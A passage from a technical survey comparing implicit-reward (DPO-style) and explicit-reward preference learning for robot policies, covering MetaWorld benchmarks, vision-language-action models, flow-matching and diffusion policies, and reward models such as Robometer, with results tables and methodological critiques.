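CPL takes both the extra labels and the factor $\lambda$ from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Their method scores a segment by how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones, and trains the policy to be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones. For a policy with fixed noise, this is nearly the same as CPL, which uses the squared distance, but CPL derives its score from the regret model. An and colleagues' method depends heavily on having plenty of unlabelled behaviour for the predictor to label.

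*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) stores the implicit reward in a Q-function instead of training a separate reward network. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for a step plus the expected value of the next state, so subtracting that value from $Q$ gives the reward for that step. The method fits these rewards to the preferences and uses the same Q-function to improve the policy. It therefore still needs reinforcement learning, while CPL needs only a supervised loss.

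### Later tests on new data

Cho and colleagues tested CPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks with two newly recorded data sets. One came from policies of similar quality, and the other mixed recordings from policies with 20% and 50% success rates, which is closer to how real data sets are produced. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks, and the last column shows their own method, *policy-labelled preference learning* (PPL).

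| Recordings | Comparisons | Supervised | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality | Dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Similar quality | Sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed quality | Dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed quality | Sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and data, often by a wide margin. CPL also lost to plain imitation of the preferred segments in 21 of them. Cho and colleagues explain this by arguing that CPL misdescribes regret. The optimal advantage assumes that the robot acts perfectly after each action, whereas they define regret by what the policy that made the recording would go on to do. Their score for a step is

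$$\alpha\big(\log\pi^*(a|s) - \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big),$$

where $\bar D$ adds up how far the recording policy $\pi$ departs from the best policy at later steps. If a skilled and a clumsy policy make the same good opening move, CPL gives the move the same score in both recordings, and PPL gives it a lower score in the clumsy one. Ignoring the later steps turns PPL back into CPL.

PPL also has an implicit reward, and it beat P-IQL on average in all four settings with about 6% as many parameters, so the implicit form alone can't explain CPL's poor results. However, PPL also uses information about which policy produced each segment. When the researchers replaced this information with a guess based on the recorded actions, performance dropped slightly on recordings of similar quality and substantially on recordings of mixed quality.

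Human labels may not favour PPL in the same way. A person who watches a short clip can't see what the robot would have done afterwards, and mistakes within the clip already lower CPL's score. This study's labels again came from a computed regret. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues, because they skipped a step that makes the value estimates more accurate on the recordings. All the methods trained on the same labels, but CPL may be more sensitive to errors in them.

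*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on ten MetaWorld tasks, using far fewer preferences. The recordings came in equal parts from four policies, ranging from poor to good. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs. PAWS is the paper's own method.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
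| Inverse preference learning | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS | 50.8 | 78.3 |

The explicit methods led with both 50 and 500 preferences. With 50, CPL did worse than behaviour cloning. With 500, it trailed P-IQL by only 3 points and won on four of the ten tasks. On four simulated walking and running tasks with 500 preferences, P-IQL led on all four. The method of An and colleagues had no unlabelled behaviour to use here and almost completely failed, with 9% success on the sweeping task and 1% on inserting a peg.

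Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two tasks. CPL reached 47.5% on the button task and 55.6% on the door task, compared with 53.2% and 64.0% for P-IQL. On the door task, both methods did worse with 50 human comparisons than behaviour cloning, which reached 73.6%.

The preference labels in the main tests did not obviously disadvantage CPL, because Taranovic and colleagues took them from the log-probabilities of their best policy, the quantity that CPL assumes people compare. However, these log-probabilities were among the estimates that disagreed with the labels of Hejna and colleagues. In their recordings, Hejna and colleagues varied the quality of behaviour mainly by adding independent noise to each action, whereas Taranovic and colleagues used a mixture of policies, which produces whole segments that are consistently good or bad. Mixed quality can't fully explain CPL's losses, since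 CPL also lost on the more uniform recordings of Cho and colleagues. Taranovic and colleagues kept the recommended settings for CPL and P-IQL, which Hejna and colleagues had tuned on 10,000 comparisons, and retuning might change the methods' ranking.

PAWS uses an explicit reward model but not conventional reinforcement learning. It trains a network to score each step, adds up the scores over a segment, and then has the policy imitate whole segments, giving much more weight to those with high totals. It doesn't weight steps by their individual scores because preferences constrain only the total, the same ambiguity that Gao and colleagues found in scores for the steps of a mathematical solution. Weighting individual steps instead reduced success with 500 preferences from 78% to 67%. P-IQL relies on such single-step scores, so a better use of the same explicit model might improve it too. The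 drawback of weighting whole segments is that a good action in a bad segment gets as little weight as the mistakes around it.

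## Can pretrained robot policies be tuned on preferences without a reward model?

Researchers have tuned pretrained robot policies directly on preferences, without a reward model, both in simulation and on physical robots, and the better methods usually beat imitation alone. Many recent policies have log-probabilities that are hard to compute, so DPO has to approximate them, and plain DPO with this approximation can ruin the policy. There is much less evidence on whether an implicit reward works better than an explicit one. Of five studies published between 2024 and 2026, only *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included reward models trained on the same preferences, and its results were mixed.

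### Policies that emit action tokens

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs actions. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, represents each action as seven values. It divides each value's range into 256 bins and predicts the seven bins one at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The log-probability of an action is therefore the sum of seven token log-probabilities, so DPO needs almost no change.

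Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO to OpenVLA's whole attempts at a task. The two attempts in a pair start from the same state with the same instruction $q$, so their partition functions cancel, as they do for two answers to one prompt. If the robot sees $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$ at step $t$, the implicit reward of an attempt is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|o_t,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|o_t,q)},$$

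and the usual DPO loss compares the two totals. The sum takes no account of luck in how the objects move, which is the difficulty that Cho and colleagues raised about robot preferences.

GRAPE ranks the attempts automatically. A vision-language model divides each one into stages, a vision model picks out key points in the scene, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The final score combines these costs with a bonus for success and the log-probability that the policy gives to the attempt. For each task, the researchers pair each of the $m$ best attempts with each of the $m$ worst, which makes $m^2$ pairs. They train on these pairs, collect new attempts from the tuned policy, and repeat. GRAPE therefore relies on an explicit scoring function, but one written by a language model rather than learned from preferences. Changing the cost functions changes what the policy learns.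 With costs for safety, the collision rate fell by 37%, and with costs for efficiency, the attempts became 11% shorter.

On a physical robot, Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials across 30 tasks, some familiar and some with new objects, backgrounds, movements or wording. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of them, compared with 39.3% for a version of DPO that used preferences about single steps and 32.3% for OpenVLA after supervised fine-tuning. On the four familiar tasks, the success rates were 67.5%, 50% and 45%. The researchers considered reinforcement learning impractical for VLAs because it needs so many new attempts. They did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same score, so GRAPE's gain over supervised fine-tuning could come from the score and the new attempts as much as from the implicit reward.

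Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, also tuned OpenVLA with DPO, using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks. For each suite, Liu made about 200 preference pairs of short action sequences by sampling from the fine-tuned policy with increasing noise in the actions. Average success rose from 62.8% to 73.2%, but Liu tested the imitation policy with one random seed for the simulator and this DPO policy with three. A second DPO policy, which differed in how its added weights were structured, scored 62% on the Object suite with the first seed and 75% with the other two, so the choice of seed can change a score by more than the average gain. With the seed that both tests shared, the second DPO policy beat the imitation policy by 4.8 points on average.

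The policy that reached 73.2% still scored lower than OpenVLA's published imitation results on three of the four suites. Liu attributes the low baseline to different settings for sampling actions.

The same paper has a small comparison with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each sampled output against the average of its group. On the Spatial suite, GRPO gained 2 points over imitation, while the DPO policies gained 2.7 points over three seeds and 6 points with the shared seed. In one of Liu's usual 50-trial tests, 2 points is one extra success. GRPO also used a reward function that Liu designed and had not explored much, so this comparison is weak evidence about rewards learned from preferences.

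### Replacing the log-probability with a prediction error

Many newer policies produce continuous actions by removing noise in steps. The VLA π0.5 uses *flow matching* to plan a chunk of future actions at once. During training, it takes a recorded chunk $a$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$a_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,a,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

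The network takes $a_t$ and the state $s$ as input and learns to predict the direction $a-\epsilon$, which leads from the noise to the action. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in about ten short steps. *Diffusion policies* work similarly, but the network usually predicts the noise mixed into the action.

Neither kind of policy computes the probability of each action while generating it. Finding the probability of a given chunk requires tracing its path back to the noise and calculating how much the network stretches or squeezes the surrounding space along the way. A one-second chunk for a two-armed robot can contain 1,000 numbers, and this calculation takes far too much compute to repeat throughout training.

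The usual solution is to measure how well the network predicts the direction towards an action. If the policy tends to produce the action, its error should be low:

$$\ell_\theta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(a_t,t,s)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction. The negative of this error takes the place of the log-probability, and the implicit reward becomes

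$$r_\theta(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)-\ell_\theta(s,a)\big).$$

It is positive when the policy predicts the action better than the reference policy. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. Wallace and colleagues had earlier made this substitution for image generators and called the method *Diffusion-DPO*.

The substitution has some theoretical support, since a suitably weighted error gives a lower bound on the log-probability of a diffusion model, and Liu relies on a similar bound for flow matching. But DPO needs the difference between two log-probabilities, and the difference between two lower bounds can overestimate or underestimate it. The correct weights also depend on the amount of noise, but Liu absorbs them into the single constant $\beta$, which is only approximately correct. To save computation, Liu measures the error at just four points between noise and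 action. With these approximations, the proof that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward no longer holds exactly.

The approximation also treats the two actions in a pair unequally. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the reward of a preferred action can never exceed $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but the error can grow indefinitely, so the reward of a rejected action has no lower limit. Once the policy predicts the preferred action well, it can reduce the loss further only by predicting the rejected one less accurately. A true log-probability ratio has no such upper limit when actions are continuous.

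Liu tuned π0.5 with this version of DPO, again on about 200 pairs per suite. The tuned policy's success rates on the four LIBERO suites were 100%, 98%, 100% and 94%, on average 1.15 points above the published imitation scores. But when Liu retested the imitation policy in the same simulator, it got the same four scores. The test therefore showed neither harm nor benefit from the approximation, though with only 50 trials per suite and so little room for improvement, it could hardly have detected a small benefit.

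### Why plain DPO can ruin a flow-matching policy

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, got much worse results with plain DPO on a two-armed physical robot that had to insert two cosmetic containers into the slots of a holder. After one round of training on 40 preference pairs, the policy succeeded in 13% of trials when the objects started in familiar places and 5% when they started in new ones. The implicit reward of the preferred actions had dropped to the order of −100, meaning the policy had become far worse than the reference policy at predicting the actions it was meant to learn. The loss was still improving because the implicit reward of the rejected actions had fallen even further. This is the continuous counterpart of likelihood displacement in language models, and it produced movements unlike either action in the pair.

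To prevent this, Wu and colleagues add a *proximal* term to the loss, which they adapted from a method for language models. For each of the two actions, the term is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big],$$

where $r$ is the action's implicit reward. It is smallest at $r=0$ and grows equally in both directions, so it anchors the size of each reward, which DPO leaves free.

In the following example, the reference policy has an error of 0.2 on both actions and $\beta$ is 3.5, the value Wu and colleagues use. The "damaged" policy predicts both actions less accurately than the reference policy.

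| Policy | Error, preferred | Error, rejected | Reward, preferred | Reward, rejected | DPO loss | DPO loss plus proximal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Improved | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.175 | −0.35 | 0.46 | 1.87 |
| Damaged | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.70 | −3.15 | 0.08 | 2.45 |

The damaged policy has the lowest DPO loss of the three. With the proximal terms added, it has the highest loss and the improved policy has the lowest. The combined loss also has a finite optimum. If the network could set the two rewards freely, the loss would be lowest at about +0.75 and −0.75, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 82%. Beyond that point, the proximal terms pull the rewards back more strongly than DPO pushes them apart.

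The language-model version also includes a reward for all the answers outside the pair. Wu and colleagues drop it because any two exact actions have zero probability in a continuous space. All the other actions together therefore have a probability of one, which makes their reward always zero.

The full loss also includes an ordinary imitation term for the preferred actions, weighted three times as heavily as the preference terms. The researchers tested the parts separately on the packing task, running 100 trials for each success rate.

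| Training loss | Familiar positions (%) | New positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13 | 5 |
| DPO and imitation | 87 | 70 |
| Imitation of preferred actions | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and proximal terms | 88 | 81 |
| All three | 94 | 91 |

Adding imitation kept DPO from collapsing, but the combination did no better than imitation alone. The rejected actions helped only with the proximal terms, and they helped most when the objects started in new places. One likely reason is that training only on good actions does little to teach a policy to avoid nearby mistakes.

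### Good and bad trajectories from the same state

DPO works best with two actions from the same state, but a physical robot can't easily try a task twice from the same point. Wu and colleagues get such pairs from human interventions. An operator watches the policy and stops it when it is about to fail. The robot then returns to its position shortly before the mistake, and a headset shows the operator an image of the scene at that moment so they can put the objects back in place. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. The failed movement becomes the rejected trajectory, and the correction becomes the preferred one.

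The loss needs a good and a bad action for each state, but the two trajectories soon diverge from their shared starting state. For a state on the failed trajectory, the bad action is what the robot did next. The researchers construct the good action from a smooth curve that leads from that state to the operator's path and then follows it. They don't start these curves in the last second of the failed trajectory, because the robot may already be touching an obstacle by then. States on the operator's path have no natural bad action, so the researchers use the same action as both the good and the bad one. The DPO gradient then cancels, which leaves only imitation and the proximal terms.

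These data contain more information than ordinary preferences because the operator shows the robot what to do, whereas a person who compares two clips only says which is better. However, the constructed good actions are guesses that no robot has carried out and nobody has judged.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of this process on four tasks: packing cosmetics, putting a cap on a pen, plugging in a USB lamp, and packing a pencil case. They collected 100, 161, 90 and 136 pairs for these tasks, respectively, and between 298 and 773 demonstrations for the initial imitation policy. The table gives success rates in per cent with π0.5 as the base model, averaged over three training runs with 100 trials each.

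| Method | Cosmetics | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of corrections, all data pooled | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 | 84.8 |
| Imitation, with more weight on new corrections | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 90.3 |
| Conditioning on good and bad labels | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 | 91.8 |
| Preferences over whole trajectories | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92.3 |
| FlowPRO | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 | 96.5 |

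FlowPRO also did best on every task with an older base model, π0. With π0.5, it beat the first imitation method by about 12 points on average, but nearly half of that lead came from giving more weight to new corrections. The second imitation method uses the same weighting as FlowPRO, so FlowPRO's 6-point lead over it is a better estimate of what the preference loss adds.

The whole-trajectory preference method follows GRAPE, but Wu and colleagues gave it the same proximal and imitation terms as FlowPRO. FlowPRO's lead of about 4 points over this method therefore comes from comparing actions state by state. A loss based only on the total for a long trajectory doesn't identify which of the many actions was the mistake.

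The conditioning baseline comes from π*0.6, a method that normally trains a separate value function to determine which actions count as improvements. Here, the researchers left out the value function, the part of the method that most resembles an explicit reward model, and took the good and bad labels directly from the operator's interventions.

### Preferences between ways of folding clothes

The interventions corrected mistakes, but people can also prefer one successful method to another. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) studied three ways each of folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each preference, they trained a reference diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations of one folding style. They then tuned it on 60 demonstrations of a second style as preferred examples and 60 of the third as rejected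 examples.

They compared four implicit-reward methods, all of which use the difference in denoising error:

- Diffusion-DPO compares a preferred demonstration with a rejected one.
- *Relative preference optimisation* (RPO) compares each preferred example with every rejected one in the batch, and gives more weight to those whose camera images look similar.
- *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs no pairs. It labels each example good or bad and moves its implicit reward above or below a baseline.
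- RKO, the researchers' own method, adds RPO's similarity weights to KTO.

The baseline was a diffusion policy that only imitated the 60 preferred demonstrations. Two robot arms did the folding, with ten trials for each policy and preference. A score of 1 means the robot completed every pick and place correctly. The averages below are over the three preferences for each item.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine preferences |
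|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

DPO beat imitation on only five of the nine preferences and was slightly worse on average, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently outperformed imitation. RKO beat imitation on all nine. With ten trials and standard deviations often above 0.3, the differences on individual preferences are uncertain.

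The pairs may have limited DPO's performance. The preferred and rejected demonstrations show the cloth in different states, so their partition functions may not cancel. Contrastive preference learning was designed to avoid this problem. KTO doesn't compare pairs, which might explain part of its advantage, although the experiment did not test this.

The preference methods also had more relevant data than the imitation baseline. They used the rejected demonstrations and started from a policy that could already fold the same item in another way. The imitation policy started from one trained on a separate folding task, though the researchers report that this pretraining made little difference to imitation. In further tests with 20 to 95 preferred demonstrations, RKO usually stayed ahead, but with 20 demonstrations of trouser folding it did worse than every other method.

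### Steering a policy towards behaviour it has never shown

None of the four studies discussed so far trained a reward model on the same preferences for comparison. Rho and colleagues did, while studying a harder problem in which the user wants behaviour that the original policy almost never produces. For example, a robot might always carry a bowl 15 cm above the table when the user wants it much higher.

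Their method, PrefPI, has an implicit reward but doesn't use the DPO loss. In each round, the policy makes a batch of attempts and the user selects the best ones. The network then learns in two modes. With a special marker in its input it learns from the selected attempts, and without the marker it learns from all the successful attempts so far. To act, the policy calculates both predictions and moves from the general one towards the preferred one, and well past it. This technique, *classifier-free guidance*, ideally gives an attempt $\tau$ the probability

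$$p_w(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p(\tau\,|\,\text{preferred})}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}.$$

At $w=1$, the policy imitates the selected attempts. Rho and colleagues set $w$ to 5 for π0.5, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes those attempts from the rest. The formula has the same form as DPO's optimal policy, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and $1/w$ in place of $\beta$. But both modes are trained only to predict actions well, so the training objective does not favor increasing any error.

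In simulation, π0.5 learned to lift a bowl 65% higher after 320 attempts. In separate runs that rewarded speed, it finished three tasks, including the bowl task, 25% to 38% faster after 400 attempts. The strongest changes lowered the success rate by 20% to 30%. On a physical arm that moved a cube to a plate, 150 attempts raised the cube's highest point from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In a separate test, another 150 attempts cut the task's time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate on the physical robot mostly stayed above 90%. These experiments compared the tuned policies only with the policies they started from.

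PrefPI could shift a policy's behaviour further when that behaviour was more varied to begin with. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5, each on 100 demonstrations with an average carrying height of 15 cm. Heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After preference tuning, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50% success.

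The comparison with other methods used diffusion policies on RoboMimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with five training runs per method. Every method had the same number of labelled attempts and received fresh labels in each round. The preferences followed measurable criteria, such as the time taken. Two of the baselines learned an explicit reward from these labels:

- FDPP trains a reward model and then tunes the policy on it with a version of PPO for diffusion policies. It had 50 labelled attempts per round and 50 more for the reinforcement learning, so it used about twice as many attempts as PrefPI.
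- DSRL also trains a reward model, but its reinforcement learning changes only the noise from which the policy starts and leaves the policy itself alone.

The other baselines were Diffusion-DPO and repeated imitation of the preferred attempts. Plain DPO was unstable here too, because it lowered its loss by increasing the error on rejected attempts, so Rho and colleagues capped how much that error could contribute to the loss.

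PrefPI changed the robot's behaviour more than the other methods did on two of the three steering tasks, where the robot had to drop a can further in a chosen direction or move it faster. FDPP made no meaningful progress on speed. On the third task, where the arm had to take a larger detour before lifting an object, FDPP achieved both a larger detour and a higher success rate than PrefPI. PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30% on that task, perhaps because the starting policy took almost exactly the same path every time. DSRL and repeated imitation changed the behaviour little on any of the three tasks.

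DPO had a measurable effect, but always a smaller one than PrefPI. FDPP, with its explicit reward, therefore did better than DPO on the detour, while DPO seems to have done better on speed. These results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because FDPP and DPO also differ in their optimisers and number of attempts. Fifty new attempts per round is also very little data for PPO. FDPP might do better with many more, though few people could run that many on a physical robot.

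Rho and colleagues also tried the more common problem of making a policy more reliable. They started with policies that succeeded about half the time on three tasks, and labelled successful attempts as preferred over failures. After five rounds, PrefPI and repeated imitation performed best, and FDPP did much worse. The researchers suspect that 50 labelled attempts per round were too few to train an accurate reward model, and that reinforcement learning then compounded its errors. Repeated imitation slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of the three tasks, so copying the successes was enough there, without an implicit or explicit reward.

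## What do explicit reward models achieve on robots?

Explicit reward models can now rank attempts by robots absent from their training data, and policies trained on their scores have improved quickly on physical robots. In one test, a pretrained policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. The reward model used in that test was trained on about a million recordings, whereas those in the PrefPI comparison had only 50 labelled attempts per round. These studies compared their reward models with other explicit rewards, imitation or plain success signals, so the results are weak evidence on whether an implicit reward would have done worse.

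### What a separate reward model adds

Calculating an implicit reward requires the probability that a policy assigns to each action, so the reward applies to only one kind of robot. A policy for a seven-jointed arm assigns no probability to the movements of a two-armed robot, and a video of a human hand contains no motor commands. An explicit reward model can take just images and an instruction as input, so it can score the single arm, the two-armed robot and the human hand.

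An explicit reward model can also score each moment of an attempt, and developers can train it with a separate target for every frame. An implicit reward also splits into scores for single steps, but preference training constrains only their total. Developers can use the explicit model's scores to stop an attempt once the task is complete, detect a failure as it happens, or pick good recordings out of a mixed collection.

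A separate reward can also be used for further reinforcement learning, but an ideal DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward at the same $\beta$, so training on that reward would not improve it. Implicit rewards can still be used to label new behaviour, as when DICE used them to label a language model's answers, but only if the policy can assign that behaviour a probability.

### Learning the reward and the policy in turns

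Before large pretrained models, robot preference learning usually followed the method of Christiano and colleagues, which alternates between training the policy on the current reward and refitting the reward model to a teacher's comparisons of the new behaviour. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this method with two simulated walking tasks and two MetaWorld tasks.

The loop keeps the comparisons close to the policy's current behavior, but each update to the reward model makes the old scores out of date. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms in the benchmark, therefore rescores all of the robot's past experience after every update.

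Earlier tests had mostly used simulated teachers that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues added teachers with human weaknesses. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chose at random with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model. A short-sighted teacher gave each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so an event ten steps before the end of a segment counted about a third as much as the last step. Others skipped pairs in which both segments had low rewards, or called two segments equal when their rewards were close.

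Both algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, teachers that could skip a pair or declare a tie were more useful than one that always picked the better segment.

### A reward model for many robots

The reward models in that loop learned one task at a time. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model for manipulation in general, starting from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Their data set has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, together with human videos and simulated attempts, and they deliberately included many failures.

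During training, the model sees an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length gives nothing away. It predicts how far the task has progressed at each frame of the first video, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which video carries out the instruction better. In an expert recording of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. For the comparison, let $h$ be the hidden representation after both videos and $f$ a small network that turns it into one number. The loss is

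$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(f(h)) & \text{if the first video is better,}\\ -\log\big(1-\sigma(f(h))\big) & \text{if the second is better,}\end{cases}$$

and training minimises the sum of this loss and the losses for progress and completion.

The Bradley-Terry reward models described so far compare videos by subtracting one reward from another, but Robometer does not. A robot later trains on Robometer's progress estimate as its reward. The comparisons affect this estimate only indirectly, through the network that all three outputs share.

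Nobody had to label the pairs by hand. An expert recording counts as better than a failed attempt at the same task, and a video that matches the instruction as better than one of a different task. A normal recording also counts as better than a copy with a stretch played backwards, which looks as if the robot is undoing its work. Failed attempts are hard to use with a progress target because nobody knows how much progress each frame represents, but a comparison only requires knowing that they failed. These labels therefore measure whether the robot succeeds at the instructed task, but not how people would like it done.

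For the main test, Liang and colleagues collected 976 recordings at three institutions with five robots and human hands. Three of these six were absent from the training data. They measured how well each model's final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Their metric, Kendall's $\tau_a$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The strongest competitor was RoboReward, a vision-language model that rates an attempt's progress from 1 to 5.

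| Reward model | Kendall's $\tau_a$ |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| Robometer's method on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, progress targets only | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full training | 0.64 |
| Robometer's losses, network without vision-language pretraining | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order. Ties count as neither right nor wrong, so RoboReward's five-point scale may lower its score. The comparisons made the largest difference to the ranking. They hardly changed how steadily predicted progress rose during successful attempts, because the version with progress targets alone had already learned this. But that version had not been taught to give failed attempts low scores. The unpretrained network also had a different architecture and only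 500 million parameters, so the missing pretraining may not fully explain its failure.

### From better scores to better policies

To test the reward on a physical arm, the researchers started from π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, and used DSRL, the algorithm from the PrefPI comparison that changes only a policy's starting noise. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to put the objects back. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

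| Task | π0 before practice | After practice with RoboReward | After practice with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The first row compares 17 successes with 11, each out of 20 trials, so the size of that lead is uncertain, but the improvement over the original policy is too large to be chance. DSRL had achieved little in the steering tests of Rho and colleagues, but its reward model there had far fewer labels, and the policy almost never made the target movements, whereas π0 already succeeded one time in five here.

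Robometer also helped robots learn from recordings, without new practice. For a robot arm absent from Robometer's training data, Liang and colleagues trained policies on a mix of expert and clumsy recordings, using implicit Q-learning, the algorithm behind P-IQL. Robometer's rewards led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, averaged over two tasks. In another test, the researchers used Robometer to search unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 clips most relevant to an instruction. Fine-tuning π0.5 on these clips gave on average 4.5 times the success rate of fine-tuning on clips from the best competing search method. The other methods also found relevant clips, but more of theirs showed failed or clumsy attempts.

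A simulated experiment links the ranking scores to these gains more directly. Policies trained from scratch on two tasks learned faster with the versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better. With the full version, they needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as with a plain success signal.

### Preferences along named axes

Robometer's scores reflect whether a robot completes a task, but people also care how it does so. One attempt at serving toast might use a spatula but drop the toast, while another succeeds by picking it up with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. An annotator who can give only one overall label has to weigh hygiene against success, and may weigh them differently next time. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators for a separate preference on each of several named axes, such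 as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for some tasks and had annotators write their own for others, including the toast task.

The reward model is again a vision-language model. It takes the video of an attempt $\tau$ and the name of an axis $l$, and outputs a score $r_\phi(\tau\,|\,l)$ for that axis. If $\tau_k^+$ is the attempt that won on axis $l_k$ and $\tau_k^-$ the one that lost, the loss for a pair is

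$$-\sum_{k}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau_k^+\,|\,l_k)-r_\phi(\tau_k^-\,|\,l_k)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the axes. The same attempt can win on one axis and lose on another. Because the axis is written as ordinary text, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. Annotators of the toast task used 41 different labels.

The policy then learns by imitation, without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on each axis, and the researchers write the standardized scores into the policy's instruction. For example, if speed scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scores 7 gets the text "speed: 1.5". The policy, which starts from π0.5, learns to produce the recorded actions given this instruction. Bad attempts are useful because they show what low scores look like. The user asks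 for high scores to get good behaviour. The researchers can then collect new attempts, label them and repeat the process.

Torne and colleagues report a gain in success rate of 38 percentage points over sparse-reward and binary-preference methods on four tasks with a physical robot arm. The table shows the success rates used to calculate this gain.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
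|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Freeform preferences | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

None of the three baselines resembles DPO. The 38-point lead is over filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. This is the sparse-reward method, because it uses only success or failure. The two binary-preference methods train an explicit reward model on a single "overall quality" label, then train the policy in the same way as the freeform method. One had as many pairs of videos as that method, and the other had several times more (1,492 instead of 295 on the toast task) to make up for getting only one label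 per pair.

The cube task exaggerates the freeform method's lead. The robot has to put a cube in whichever of three bowls the user names, and a single overall preference cannot represent that choice, so the baselines succeeded only about one time in three, roughly what guessing would achieve. Without this task, the freeform method averages 73% and filtered behaviour cloning 40%. This 33-point lead is still large, although each result comes from only 20 trials.

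The simulated results suggest that part of the gain comes from how the policy uses the reward. On a task of putting two objects into boxes in the right order, the freeform method succeeded 84% of the time and the better single-preference baseline 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Another version of the freeform method, which averaged the scores from all the axes and used the result to weight the imitation loss, succeeded 18% of the time, although its reward model came from the same kind of preferences.

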